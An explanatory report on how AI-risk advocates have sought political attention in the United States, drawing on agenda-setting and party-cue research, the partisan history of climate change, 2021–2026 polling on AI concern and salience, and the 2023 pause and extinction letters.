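# Raising AI risk in politics: how advocates have tried, and how partisanship shapes public attention

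## How issues win public attention and become partisan

AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe or human extinction. Since 2023, advocates have tried to make it an ordinary political issue, mostly in the United States. They have published open letters, drafted bills, briefed legislators, and canvassed for support at voters' doors and in the street. Some have funded super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Much of the fighting has been over preemption, in which a federal law or order stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules.

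Much of the worry about AI is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Most voters know AI better through everyday harms they can already see, such as job loss, higher electricity bills, fraud and harm to children. Someone may want stricter AI rules for either reason, so support for the rules does not show which concern is behind it.

In American polls, Republicans and Democrats worry about AI almost equally, and few voters in either party rank it as their top issue. Political scientists have studied for half a century how such issues win public attention and why they so often divide the parties afterward.

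### Worrying about an issue and ranking it first

Imagine a pollster who puts five questions about AI to 1,000 voters, 500 from each party.

| Question and answer | Republicans | Democrats | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does advanced AI worry you? "Yes" | 350 (70%) | 360 (72%) | Concern |
| Which issue matters most to your vote? "AI" | 10 (2%) | 10 (2%) | Salience |
| Did you follow any news about AI this week? "Yes" | 100 (20%) | 110 (22%) | Engagement: attention |
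| Should the government require safety tests? "Yes" | 375 (75%) | 400 (80%) | Engagement: stated opinion |
| Have you contacted an official about AI this year? "Yes" | 5 (1%) | 5 (1%) | Engagement: action |

In polls, 71 percent of people say AI worries them, but only 2 percent name it when asked which issue matters most to them or decides their vote. The first question measures concern and the second measures salience. The results are compatible because people can worry about many issues at once, while the salience question allows only one answer.

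Engagement includes attention, stated opinion and action, and any of these can change without the others. A campaign might double the number of people who follow AI news without getting any more people to call Congress, so a claim that something "raised engagement" is of little use unless we know which kind.

The partisan gap is the difference in percentage points between Republicans and Democrats on the same question, here two points on worry and five on safety tests. Polarization is the process by which the two parties' supporters move to opposite sides of an issue. It could still begin soon after a poll finds a small gap.

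### Attention is scarce

Voters have little time for public affairs, and a front page holds only a handful of stories. Most people have no firsthand experience of issues like foreign policy or the federal budget, so they learn from the news which ones matter. Researchers call this agenda-setting. When editors give an issue more space and a better position, people see it more often and think of it when asked to name the country's main problems, even if their opinions about it haven't changed.

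The classic test is *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), in which McCombs and Shaw studied the 1968 presidential campaign in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They asked 100 voters who had not yet firmly chosen a candidate which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they collected the nine newspapers, magazines and television programs that supplied almost all the town's political news, and measured how much emphasis each issue received. The voters' priorities closely matched the media's, with a correlation of 0.967 for major stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the priorities of voters who leaned toward a candidate were closer to the news as a whole than to the news about that candidate's party, so voters did not take their priorities mainly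 from news about their own side.

These correlations are not decisive. The campaign had only about five main issues, and with so few points a high correlation can easily occur by chance. The study also compared voters as a group with the media as a group, at a single time, so editors may have followed their readers, or both may have responded to events in 1968 such as the Vietnam War. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations did not prove the effect. Still, the great majority of later comparisons, some over much longer periods, have produced correlations of 0.5 or higher.

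Getting people to see an issue as important is also different from getting them to vote on it. Many researchers had believed that heavy coverage makes voters judge politicians by the issue covered, an effect they call priming. Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, re-examined four supposed cases using repeated interviews with the same people (panel data), and argued that learning and opinion change explained them better. Lenz extended the work in a 2012 book, *Follow the Leader?*. According to Magazinnik's summary of the book for students, *The Rational Voter?*, people's approval of the president came to reflect their earlier judgments of economic performance when the economy became more prominent, but the same did not happen with ten other policy issues. These results give little reason to expect that headlines about AI will by themselves lead people to vote on it.

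### Voters take positions from their party

A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which supporters may follow. Following one is often reasonable, since few people have time to read a bill and most trust their own party to share their values. For example, a voter with no firm view of a new proposal hears that their party favors it, infers that it must fit their values, and then finds reasons why it does.

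*Party Over Policy*, a 2003 paper by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, shows how far this can go. Cohen recruited 79 students with strong views on welfare, 48 liberals and 31 conservatives, and gave each what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare proposal. Some read about a plan more generous than any real one, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance, food stamps and two years of college tuition. Others read about a plan harsher than any real one, with $250 a month, partial insurance and a lifetime limit of eighteen months. Cohen varied the party endorsement separately. In half the reports, 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans supported the plan, and in the other half the figures were reversed.

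On a scale from 1 to 7, liberal students' support for the plan averaged 5.46 when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservative students' support averaged 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 without it. Whether the plan was lavish or harsh made no detectable difference to either group's support. Yet the students rated their own philosophy of government (5.88) and the details of the proposal (5.71) as the main influences on their opinion, far above what the typical Democrat or Republican believes (3.25).

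Plans did better when they came from the unexpected party, which Cohen had not predicted. With Republican backing, the generous plan scored 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. Endorsers may be more persuasive when they seem to depart from their party's usual position, which matters for a cause seeking sponsors in both parties.

Cohen's sample was small and unusually partisan. Every report also set one party against the other, so the experiment cannot show what happens when both parties endorse the same thing. Party cues are not always so strong. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague found that people who receive clear information about a policy rely less on their party, while urging them to think harder makes no measurable difference. This is hard to reconcile with Cohen's results, because his students also had clear information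 and remembered it accurately. Cohen's account suggests that cues should matter most for policies whose merits are ambiguous and for issues where party membership seems relevant.

Outside the laboratory, when Republican voters and Republican politicians agree, it is hard to tell which group moved first. Lenz addressed this by interviewing the same voters before and after a change. According to Magazinnik's summary, people who changed their minds about a politician's performance later changed their minds about the politician, but people who changed their minds about an issue did not. Most voters who agree with their party on an issue came to agree by adopting the party's position.

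### Conflict makes news

The fight over a bill gives reporters something new to cover every day, even though the bill's contents can stay the same for months. Fights also entertain, and quoting both sides satisfies the usual idea of fairness. Atkinson's *Combative Politics* cites a survey in which 39 percent of American journalists said objectivity meant expressing each side's position fairly, while 28 percent said it meant getting past both sides to the hard facts.

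The political scientist Mary Layton Atkinson studied thirty years of *New York Times* articles about lawmaking and found that only 3 percent dealt mainly with the details of policy. She also compared coverage of the laws on another scholar's list of important legislation. Laws that passed by slim majorities received five times more coverage than those with overwhelming support from both parties, she said on the Niskanen Center podcast episode *How media coverage of Congress limits policymaking*.

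News coverage of Congress emphasizes conflict partly because of a taste for drama, but also because Congress agrees quickly and stays deadlocked for longer. *On the Congress Beat* (Curry, Lee and Oldham, 2024) examined coverage of COVID relief, which Congress passed in a series of large and mostly bipartisan laws. More than half of the newspaper articles were about conflict and stalemate and about a third were about progress, Oldham said in an interview, *How Does Media Affect Our Perceptions of Congress?* (Kosar and Oldham, 2024). The big laws took days, while the deadlock of mid-2020 lasted months, and newspaper reporters assigned to Congress had to write throughout. Network television, which covers Congress only occasionally, had the opposite balance, with about 45 percent of its stories about progress and 35 percent about conflict.

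Social media give politicians a similar incentive. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analyzed 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and members of Congress. They counted the words that referred to each political side, such as politicians' names or "left-wing", and adjusted for factors such as follower count. Each additional word about the opposing side was associated with 67 percent higher odds of a post being shared. For members of Congress, the increase ranged from 65 to 180 percent, depending on party and platform. Each word about a member's own side was associated with 25 percent fewer retweets for Democrats and 15 percent fewer for Republicans.

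These are correlations, and sharing a post takes little effort. It doesn't necessarily mean that someone has changed an opinion or a vote. The word count also ignores tone, so it includes friendly mentions of colleagues in the other party. The case that hostility drives sharing rests on the strong link between words about opponents and "angry" reactions, and on the most popular examples, which were attacks.

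This kind of publicity can make a law harder to pass. In one of Atkinson's experiments, everyone read about the same Democratic education bill and the same Republican objections to it. Some read that lawmakers were working out their differences, others that the bill had set off a partisan brawl. Those who read about the brawl were more likely to think that lawmaking was broken. Across several such studies, Atkinson found that heated debate lowers support for a bill even among people who like its contents, including supporters of the party that proposed it. President Clinton's health plan is one of the cases. In 1994, 74 percent of Americans wanted universal coverage, but the plan to provide it grew steadily less popular as the parties fought over it. John Lovett, a political scientist who appeared on the same Niskanen Center episode, described a similar effect inside Congress. Coverage draws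 in rank-and-file members with their own versions of the bill, which makes it harder for leaders to assemble a majority.

### A small group that votes on one issue

An issue public is the minority of voters who care intensely about one issue and may vote on it. It can sway an election more than a large majority with only a mild interest in the issue. In the invented poll above, the issue public for AI is at most the 20 people who named AI as the issue that matters most. If a candidate is about to win those 1,000 voters by 510 to 490, and 11 of the 20 switch to the other candidate over AI, the other candidate wins by 501 to 499. Another 690 voters are also worried about AI, but they vote on prices or immigration, so both candidates can ignore that worry without losing votes.

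The arithmetic works only if the 20 want the same thing, are willing to desert a candidate of their own party, and know where the candidates stand. A group that divides ten against ten has no effect. In interviews repeated over the course of one campaign, the importance people attached to an issue did not reliably predict what they knew or learned about the candidates' positions on it. An organization can supply that knowledge by canvassing or publishing endorsements. Primary elections make it easier to desert a candidate, because all the candidates belong to one party and voters need not cross party lines. Either side of an issue can have a concentrated minority. A company or an industry that cares intensely about avoiding regulation can act as one, using money instead of votes.

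### How climate change became partisan

In the early 1970s people commonly said that protecting the environment would unite the nation. Richard Nixon, a Republican president, signed several of the period's main environmental laws, and as late as 1997 Republicans and Democrats held nearly the same views on global warming. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and two colleagues commissioned a survey of 688 adults just before a White House climate conference that October, and another of 725 adults after the Kyoto treaty negotiations that December. They described the results in Resources' *American Opinion on Global Warming*.

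Hundreds of news stories appeared between the two surveys, along with advertisements by business and advocacy groups. President Clinton and Vice President Gore argued for action, and many prominent Republicans expressed doubt. The campaign won attention. The share of people who had recently seen a news story on the subject rose from 48 to 56 percent, and the share who had given it at least moderate thought rose from 54 to 65 percent. National opinion seemed hardly to change, with 77 percent believing beforehand that the world had been warming and 79 percent afterwards. But that belief rose from 72 to 86 percent among strong Democrats and only from 68 to 69 percent among strong Republicans, widening the gap between them from 4 points to 17. On whether warming would continue, the shift was mainly among strong Republicans, whose belief that it would fell from 67 to 55 percent.

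The split opened mainly among people who said they knew little or nothing about the subject. Their partisan gap on whether warming had been happening grew from 1 point to 20, while the gap among those who said they knew more grew from 9 to 11. The least informed in the two parties moved apart, which suggests they were following party cues. If the news had simply been teaching people facts, both groups should have moved in the same direction. The exact sizes of the gaps are somewhat uncertain because these subgroups were small parts of each survey and the two surveys interviewed different people.

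The gap kept growing. The table gives the share of Americans who told the polling company Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. The figures for 1997 and 2008 come from Dunlap, in *Climate-Change Views*, and those for 2026 from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 47% | 46% | 1 point | 48% |
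| 2008 | 41% | 76% | 35 points | 61% |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 points | 61% |

The national figure is the same in 2008 and 2026, so it does not show what changed in between. Dunlap, a sociologist, attributes the Republican shift to conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh and then to the party's leaders, whom ordinary Republicans followed.

This was not clearly a defeat for climate advocates. In March 2026, 44 percent of Americans worried "a great deal" about the climate, close to the record of 46 percent, though only 6 percent of Republicans did. The issue had gained the support of a large party, but progress on it had come to depend on that party winning elections. Gallup notes that the Obama and Biden administrations took strong steps on climate change and that the Trump administration has worked to reverse them.

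### The trade-off between agreement and attention

Bipartisan framing means presenting an issue or proposal as one that both parties support or care about. Its appeal, as the climate example shows, is that a party's supporters have no cue to reject an idea as long as no party leader takes a side. Most American laws also pass with support from both parties. According to the Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship*, more than 90 percent of the laws enacted since 2012 had the votes of at least a tenth of the minority party's members of Congress.

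When the parties agree on an issue, it avoids partisan rejection, but reporters have no conflict to cover and politicians have no opponents to attack online. The events of 1997 brought both attention and division, and it is hard to see how the White House could have gained that attention without risking division.

How much this matters depends on whether advocates need public attention. Roll Call (2022) lists major laws that passed "to little fanfare" in 2017 and 2018, including a criminal justice reform, a package against opioid abuse and the creation of a federal cybersecurity agency. A technical AI bill with no powerful opponents might also pass quietly, but one with well-funded opponents probably needs public pressure, and therefore media coverage. Atkinson advises activists that publicity for a problem can build agreement that something should be done, but that they cannot then control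 which solution people attach to it.

There may be a way around the trade-off, because a conflict can set the public against companies, states against Washington, or one wing of a party against another, instead of one party against the other. Atkinson's later research found that opinion on equality for women, Black Americans and gay people shifted durably when social movements led the argument instead of the parties, but those shifts took 30 to 50 years.

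Agenda-setting theory predicts that AI risk will rise and fall among voters' priorities with the amount of news coverage, whatever the coverage is about. Voters' concern should change less because it is already high. Lenz's results suggest that even if the issue ranks higher, it may not change many votes.

Research on party cues predicts that the partisan gap in opinion on AI will stay small as long as leaders are silent or disagree among themselves, and will grow quickly once a president or a party leadership takes a clear side. The gap should appear first among people who know least about AI. Opinion on catastrophic risk is especially easy for parties to influence, because the risk is technical and nobody has yet experienced it. Parties should have less influence on opinion about everyday AI harms, such as higher electricity bills, which are harder to reinterpret.

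If conflict makes news, a vote that splits Congress or a public feud between politicians and AI companies will get more coverage than any joint statement by members of both parties, but the bills involved will lose some support the longer the fight goes on. Bipartisan framing should then help protect public support for the bills but draw little attention to them. Issue publics, the small groups of people who care strongly about a particular issue, should be almost undetectable in national polls. Their influence would show in close races, in primaries and in how legislators treat the few constituents who call about AI.

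## Widespread worry about AI, and how few voters put it first

American pollsters began asking about AI before advocates took the subject to voters, so their polls show what each party's supporters thought beforehand and how their views have changed since. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked since 2021, in nearly the same words, whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally.

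### How the parties drew level

The table gives the share who felt more concerned than excited. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party among that party's supporters.

| Survey | Adults interviewed | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10,260 | 45% | 31% | 14 points | 37% |
| July–August 2023 | 11,201 | about 59% | 46% | about 13 points | 52% |
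| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | 51% | 1 point | 50% |

The 2021 party figures come from Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022), and the 2023 sample size comes from Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023). *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) gives the later party figures and reports that Republican concern fell by 9 points after 2023. That drop implies a 2023 figure of about 59 percent.

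Republicans were clearly the more worried party at first, but by June 2025 the difference between the parties was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the rise in the national figure came between 2022 and 2023, soon after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared, when it jumped from 38 to 52 percent. It has hardly moved since, and was again 52 percent in June 2026 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The small changes in between could be sampling error, since the 2026 survey of 3,488 adults had a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

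As with climate change, the national level of worry about AI held steady while groups within the public moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2025, Republicans became less worried and Democrats more worried, but unlike on climate change, this brought the parties closer together. From 2024 to 2026, concern rose from 39 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 56 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64.

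The first survey, by Pew in 2021, was worded slightly differently from the later ones. It asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and defined them as programs that learn tasks people do, such as recognizing speech or pictures, according to SF Magazine's *The gradual acceptance of AI*. The wording may have affected the level of concern, but there is no obvious reason it would affect one party more than the other.

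A more serious limit is that the question covers every kind of worry about AI. In 2021 Pew asked people who were more concerned than excited to explain why in their own words. Among them, 19 percent mentioned lost jobs, 16 percent mentioned privacy, surveillance or hacking, and 8 percent mentioned AI becoming too powerful. The concerned group was 37 percent of adults, so about 3 percent of the public gave that last answer. Reasons have probably changed since then, but everyday harms are still a prominent concern. In June 2026, 71 percent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 percent in 2024. So although the parties are nearly equal in their general concern about AI, they may not be in their concern about AI risk.

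### Trust in the government to regulate AI

Republicans and Democrats differed on whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In a separate Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to do so, while a third of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union.

In 2024, with Joe Biden as president, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI. By February 2026, with Donald Trump in office, the figures were 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats, according to Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 adults. People were probably judging whoever ran the government, since few can have learned much about the agencies that would do the regulating.

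That reason applies less well to AI companies, because elections do not change who runs them. In 2024, 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the figure had fallen to 53 percent among Republicans and risen to 65 percent among Democrats. The Trump administration had meanwhile made rapid AI development a priority. The split therefore fits the prediction that a partisan gap opens once a president takes a side, but it does not prove it, because the surveys did not measure whether people knew the president's position.

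### Similar worry, different demands

Three other surveys, all between October 2025 and March 2026, help show where the parties part.

The University of Wisconsin's survey is the oldest. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults online from October 7 to 16, 2025, although their report, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, is dated June 2026. They first described AI with examples such as self-driving cars, photo applications and medical research. They then asked how risky AI will be for society, for the average American and "for you personally", on a five-level scale. Given those examples, people who answered "risky" could have had many things in mind besides catastrophe.

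NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3, 2026, using a Republican and a Democratic polling firm jointly. Smith (2026) reported in *Poll* that 57 percent thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, while 34 percent thought the opposite. Forty-six percent felt negatively about AI, and 26 percent felt positively.

The third survey, by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, polled 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 42 percent expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years, while 17 percent expected a positive effect. It also reports that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

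| Survey | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, October 2025 | AI will be risky for society (top two levels of five) | 47% | 49% | 2 points |
| Pew, February 2026 | Little or no confidence in AI companies | 53% | 65% | 12 points |
| Pew, February 2026 | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 61% | 74% | 13 points |
| NBC News, February–March 2026 | Negative feelings about AI | 33% | 56% | 23 points |
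| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 53% | 77% | 24 points |

Republicans and Democrats gave nearly the same answer about how risky AI is but differed on whom to trust and what the government should do, though a majority in each party wanted more regulation. Timing may explain part of the pattern, because the Wisconsin interviews took place at least four months before the others. Republican worry had been falling and Democratic worry rising, so the near-tie in 2025 may have occurred as Democratic worry was overtaking Republican worry.

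The partisan gap is much wider when a question names politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said Harris would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI regulation also drew the most "about the same" answers, at 24 percent. AI is less partisan than other issues only in the sense that more people have no view about which party handles it better.

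### What voters rank first

Concern remained high into the fall of 2026. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew's figure on a similar question in February was 63 percent. In another October poll, by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good (Political Wire, 2026, *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*).

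Very few of these people put AI first. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter *Transformer*, collected results from two October polls, one by the *New York Times* with Siena and the other by Reuters with Ipsos. Three other polls from 2026 asked similar questions. The news outlet Puck (2026) published one, and Jain (2026) presented another for the magazine *The Argument* in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) describes the third, by the progressive polling project Navigator Research.

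| Poll | What voters named | Share naming AI |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding their vote, free choice | under 0.5% (AI or data centers) |
| Puck, July | Most important issue facing the country, from a list | 2% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the US | 3% |
| Puck, July | First or second most important issue, from the same list | 4% |
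| *The Argument*, May–June | Top two issues | 6% |
| Navigator, September | A policy priority for the president | 16% |

The measured salience of AI depends heavily on the question, ranging from almost no voters to one in six, so no single figure is definitive. People are more likely to choose AI from a list, which reminds them of it, than to think of it themselves. Calling AI a priority also commits a voter to less than calling it the most important issue.

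Voters do seem to be giving AI more priority, though from a very low base. Navigator's figure more than doubled between December 2025 and September 2026. In the *Times*/Siena poll of battleground states, fewer than 1 percent of respondents named AI, but it still ranked above crime, gun policy and racism. Such comparisons are unreliable because half a percent of 1,000 voters is five people, which is also too few to compare Republicans with Democrats.

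*The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters about both their beliefs and their priorities between May 29 and June 3, 2026. It found that 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 25 percent of the full sample thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2 percent, or some 60 people, who thought extinction was likely and ranked AI in their top two, about one in fourteen of those who thought extinction was likely.

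Since 6 percent of all voters ranked AI in their top two, the other 4 percent must have come from the 73 percent who did not call extinction likely, or about one in 18 of that group. By this arithmetic, voters who expected extinction were only slightly more likely to rank AI highly, and most voters who ranked it highly had some other reason. Rounding makes the comparison rough. The share of all voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two could be anywhere from 1 to 3 percent, which is between one in 27 and one in nine of those who expected extinction.

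Jain's headline also goes too far with the words "don't care", since the voters could name only two issues.

### How far to trust answers about extinction

Small changes in a survey question can produce very different answers about the risk of extinction. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of about 28 surveys from that year, cites two that asked for the chance of extinction by 2100. The median answer was 1 percent in one and 15 percent in the other. Most people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but when pollsters asked about AI alongside nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, people worried more about the others.

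Some of these answers are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent can sensibly want the government to reduce it without calling it "likely". The 27 percent in *The Argument*'s poll is the share of voters who accepted the word "likely", not an estimate of the danger. The two medians are harder to reconcile. AI Impacts concluded that people's real estimates, if they have any, must be well below 15 percent, because respondents see several other threats as bigger.

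Some answers are also careless. In three surveys from 2023, between 6 and 22 percent of people agreed that AI was already smarter than humans. A few may have understood the question in an unusual way, but a small share of respondents will agree to almost anything. If *The Argument*'s respondents were similar, several of its 27 points may come from careless answers.

Responses also depend on the options a poll offers. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute asked whether the country should slow down or speed up AI development. Slower was chosen by 72 percent and faster by 12 percent. When another poll that year included the option of continuing at about the same pace, 39 percent chose it, 33 percent chose slower, and 11 percent chose faster.

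The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group that says it aims to educate policymakers and the public about the need for oversight to reduce "the catastrophic risks posed by superintelligence". Its sister organization lobbies for AI legislation. In early 2026 the institute polled 2,830 likely voters in ten closely contested House districts and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races. In both polls 81 percent preferred "guardrails" on AI, while 8 percent in the districts and 6 percent in the states preferred no regulation (AI Policy Institute, *New Polling*, 2026).

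The institute found that 55 percent of voters in the Senate states were more concerned about AI's risks and 19 percent were more excited about its growth. Pew's figures for all adults were 52 and 9 percent, so the institute's measure of concern is not unusual. Its question about guardrails is less informative, because a voter who is content with the present rules can choose guardrails over no regulation. Annenberg also offered the answer "about the right amount", which 26 percent of respondents chose. Annenberg's 65 percent for "too little" is therefore a better measure of demand for new rules than the institute's 81 percent for guardrails.

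Advocates' polls can find less support for pausing AI than commercial polls do. In 2023, 49 percent supported a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research in a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, while 58 percent supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development in a poll by the commercial firm YouGov. AI Impacts warned that Data for Progress, Rethink Priorities and the policy consultancy Public First, which also polled on AI that year, might have agendas too.

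### Why so few rank AI first

Voters consider other problems more pressing than AI. The economy led the *Times*/Siena poll with 22 percent. In Puck's poll, 29 percent of voters named the cost of living as the most important issue, and 45 percent named it first or second. Most voters rank several issues above AI, not just the cost of living. Only 2 percent named AI second, the same share that named it first, while "jobs and the economy" rose from 9 percent of first choices to 14 percent of second choices.

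Some of those other answers may reflect concern about AI. A voter who blames a data center for a higher electricity bill will probably name the cost of living. Hashim and colleagues argue that AI feeds into worries about corruption, job loss and electricity bills in this way. If so, salience polls understate the political importance of everyday AI harms. They are less likely to substantially understate concern about extinction, which does not fit easily under any other heading on Puck's list.

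Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, think the danger remains theoretical until people see it in their own lives. They compare it to abortion, where polls did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. In surveys, more people see a danger to society than to themselves. In the Wisconsin survey, 49 percent rated AI as highly risky for society, 35 percent for the average American and 24 percent for themselves. In Pew's February survey, 40 percent expected AI to harm society over twenty years and 31 percent expected it to harm them personally.

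Climate change fits this account too. Many Americans worry a great deal about it, but only 2 percent ranked the environment and climate change first in Puck's poll. But distance cannot be the whole explanation. Data centers are visible and local, and 49 percent of Americans opposed a new one in their area in Annenberg's poll, yet the *Times*/Siena figure of under 0.5 percent includes data centers.

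Perhaps many people do not fully believe their own answers about extinction. Someone who really thought AI was likely to kill everyone should be far more likely than other voters to rank it highly, but in *The Argument*'s poll the difference was slight. The gap between answers about risk to society and risk to oneself also suggests this. Extinction would kill everyone, so people who answered those two questions differently were probably thinking of something milder. But sincere believers might also leave AI off their list because they expect extinction in a distant century or see no way for a politician to prevent it, and there is no way to distinguish them from the doubters using the poll.

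Voters may also have no party to turn to. In the NBC poll, 20 percent said Republicans were better at handling AI and 19 percent said Democrats, while 33 percent said neither was good and 24 percent said they were about the same. Both parties scored lower on AI than either did on any other issue in the poll. Bill McInturff, one of the pollsters, called the issue "up for grabs". In October, most voters told Reuters/Ipsos that neither Trump's administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

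How many voters favor neither party on AI also depends partly on the question. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported that in a September *Times*/Siena poll 42 percent trusted Republicans more on AI and 40 percent trusted Democrats more. The lead was within the margin of error, but 82 percent picked a party, twice the share in the NBC poll. Many of them may simply have named the party they usually support.

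AI decides few votes partly because no party champions the issue. That does not explain why only 3 percent told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was the country's most important problem, since people can name a problem even if no candidate promises to solve it. Politicians, in turn, may see little reason to take a firm position on an issue that so few voters put first.

A clear choice between candidates could matter a great deal to the few voters who put AI first. Brad Carson, who leads a network of political committees that favor AI safety rules, says politics is "about stitching together intense voters", even when they are a small fraction of the electorate. Hashim and colleagues point to abortion and gun safety, which most voters have never ranked among their top five issues but which can still swing elections. National polls show that few voters put AI first, but not whether those voters are united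 enough to swing an election.

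## The expert letters of 2023 and the first party divide

The first large campaign to bring AI risk to the public's attention began in 2023 and relied on experts' signatures. The leaders of the two main American parties had not yet taken clear sides. By the summer of 2024, Republicans were promising to repeal the federal government's main attempt to address AI risk.

### A six-month pause and a single sentence

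The campaign opened with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from new technology. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not quickly agree. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

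The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Early signatories included more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, and the total eventually passed 31,000. The letter leaked before the institute was ready to check names, and pranksters added the names of some people who had not signed. Elon Musk's signature was genuine. No executives of the major AI companies signed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), and Musk was soon reported to be backing a rival to ChatGPT.

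On May 30 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a 22-word statement declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They did not ask for a particular law or a pause. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was short so that experts who disagreed about the exact dangers and remedies could all sign it. Hendrycks also wanted to correct the belief that only "a handful of doomers" were worried.

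The organizers appealed to authority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) introduces the signatories by their credentials: three winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest honor), the two most cited computer scientists, and writers of standard textbooks. Few people could judge whether an AI system might escape human control, so they needed someone to trust. Neither the letter nor the statement refers to a political party. A party's endorsement would have given the other party's supporters a reason to doubt the warning.

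But experts can disagree. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign.

### What the public thought

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, polled Americans online about both letters. It recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and used a statistical model to adjust the results to the adult population. In April it told respondents that some technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause and that others disagreed. In June, days after the second letter, it showed a new sample the 22-word statement itself.

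| | Pause, April 2023 | Extinction statement, June 2–3, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults polled | 2,444 | 2,407 |
| Support | 51% | 58% |
| Oppose | 25% | 22% |
| Neutral | 20% | 18% |
| Worry about AI in daily life only a little or not at all | 72% | 68% |

Support for the pause did not vary by party, but Democrats were more favorable than Republicans to a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Seventy percent of all respondents favored such an agency. Rethink Priorities suggested that people may have pictured the companies pausing voluntarily. If so, the parties already differed on the government's role six months before President Biden acted on AI.

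There are signs that the opinions people stated in these polls were shallow. When the April respondents had to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war. In the June poll, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 15 percent, which AI Impacts found too high to believe. The average was 26 percent, but the most common answer was about 1 percent.

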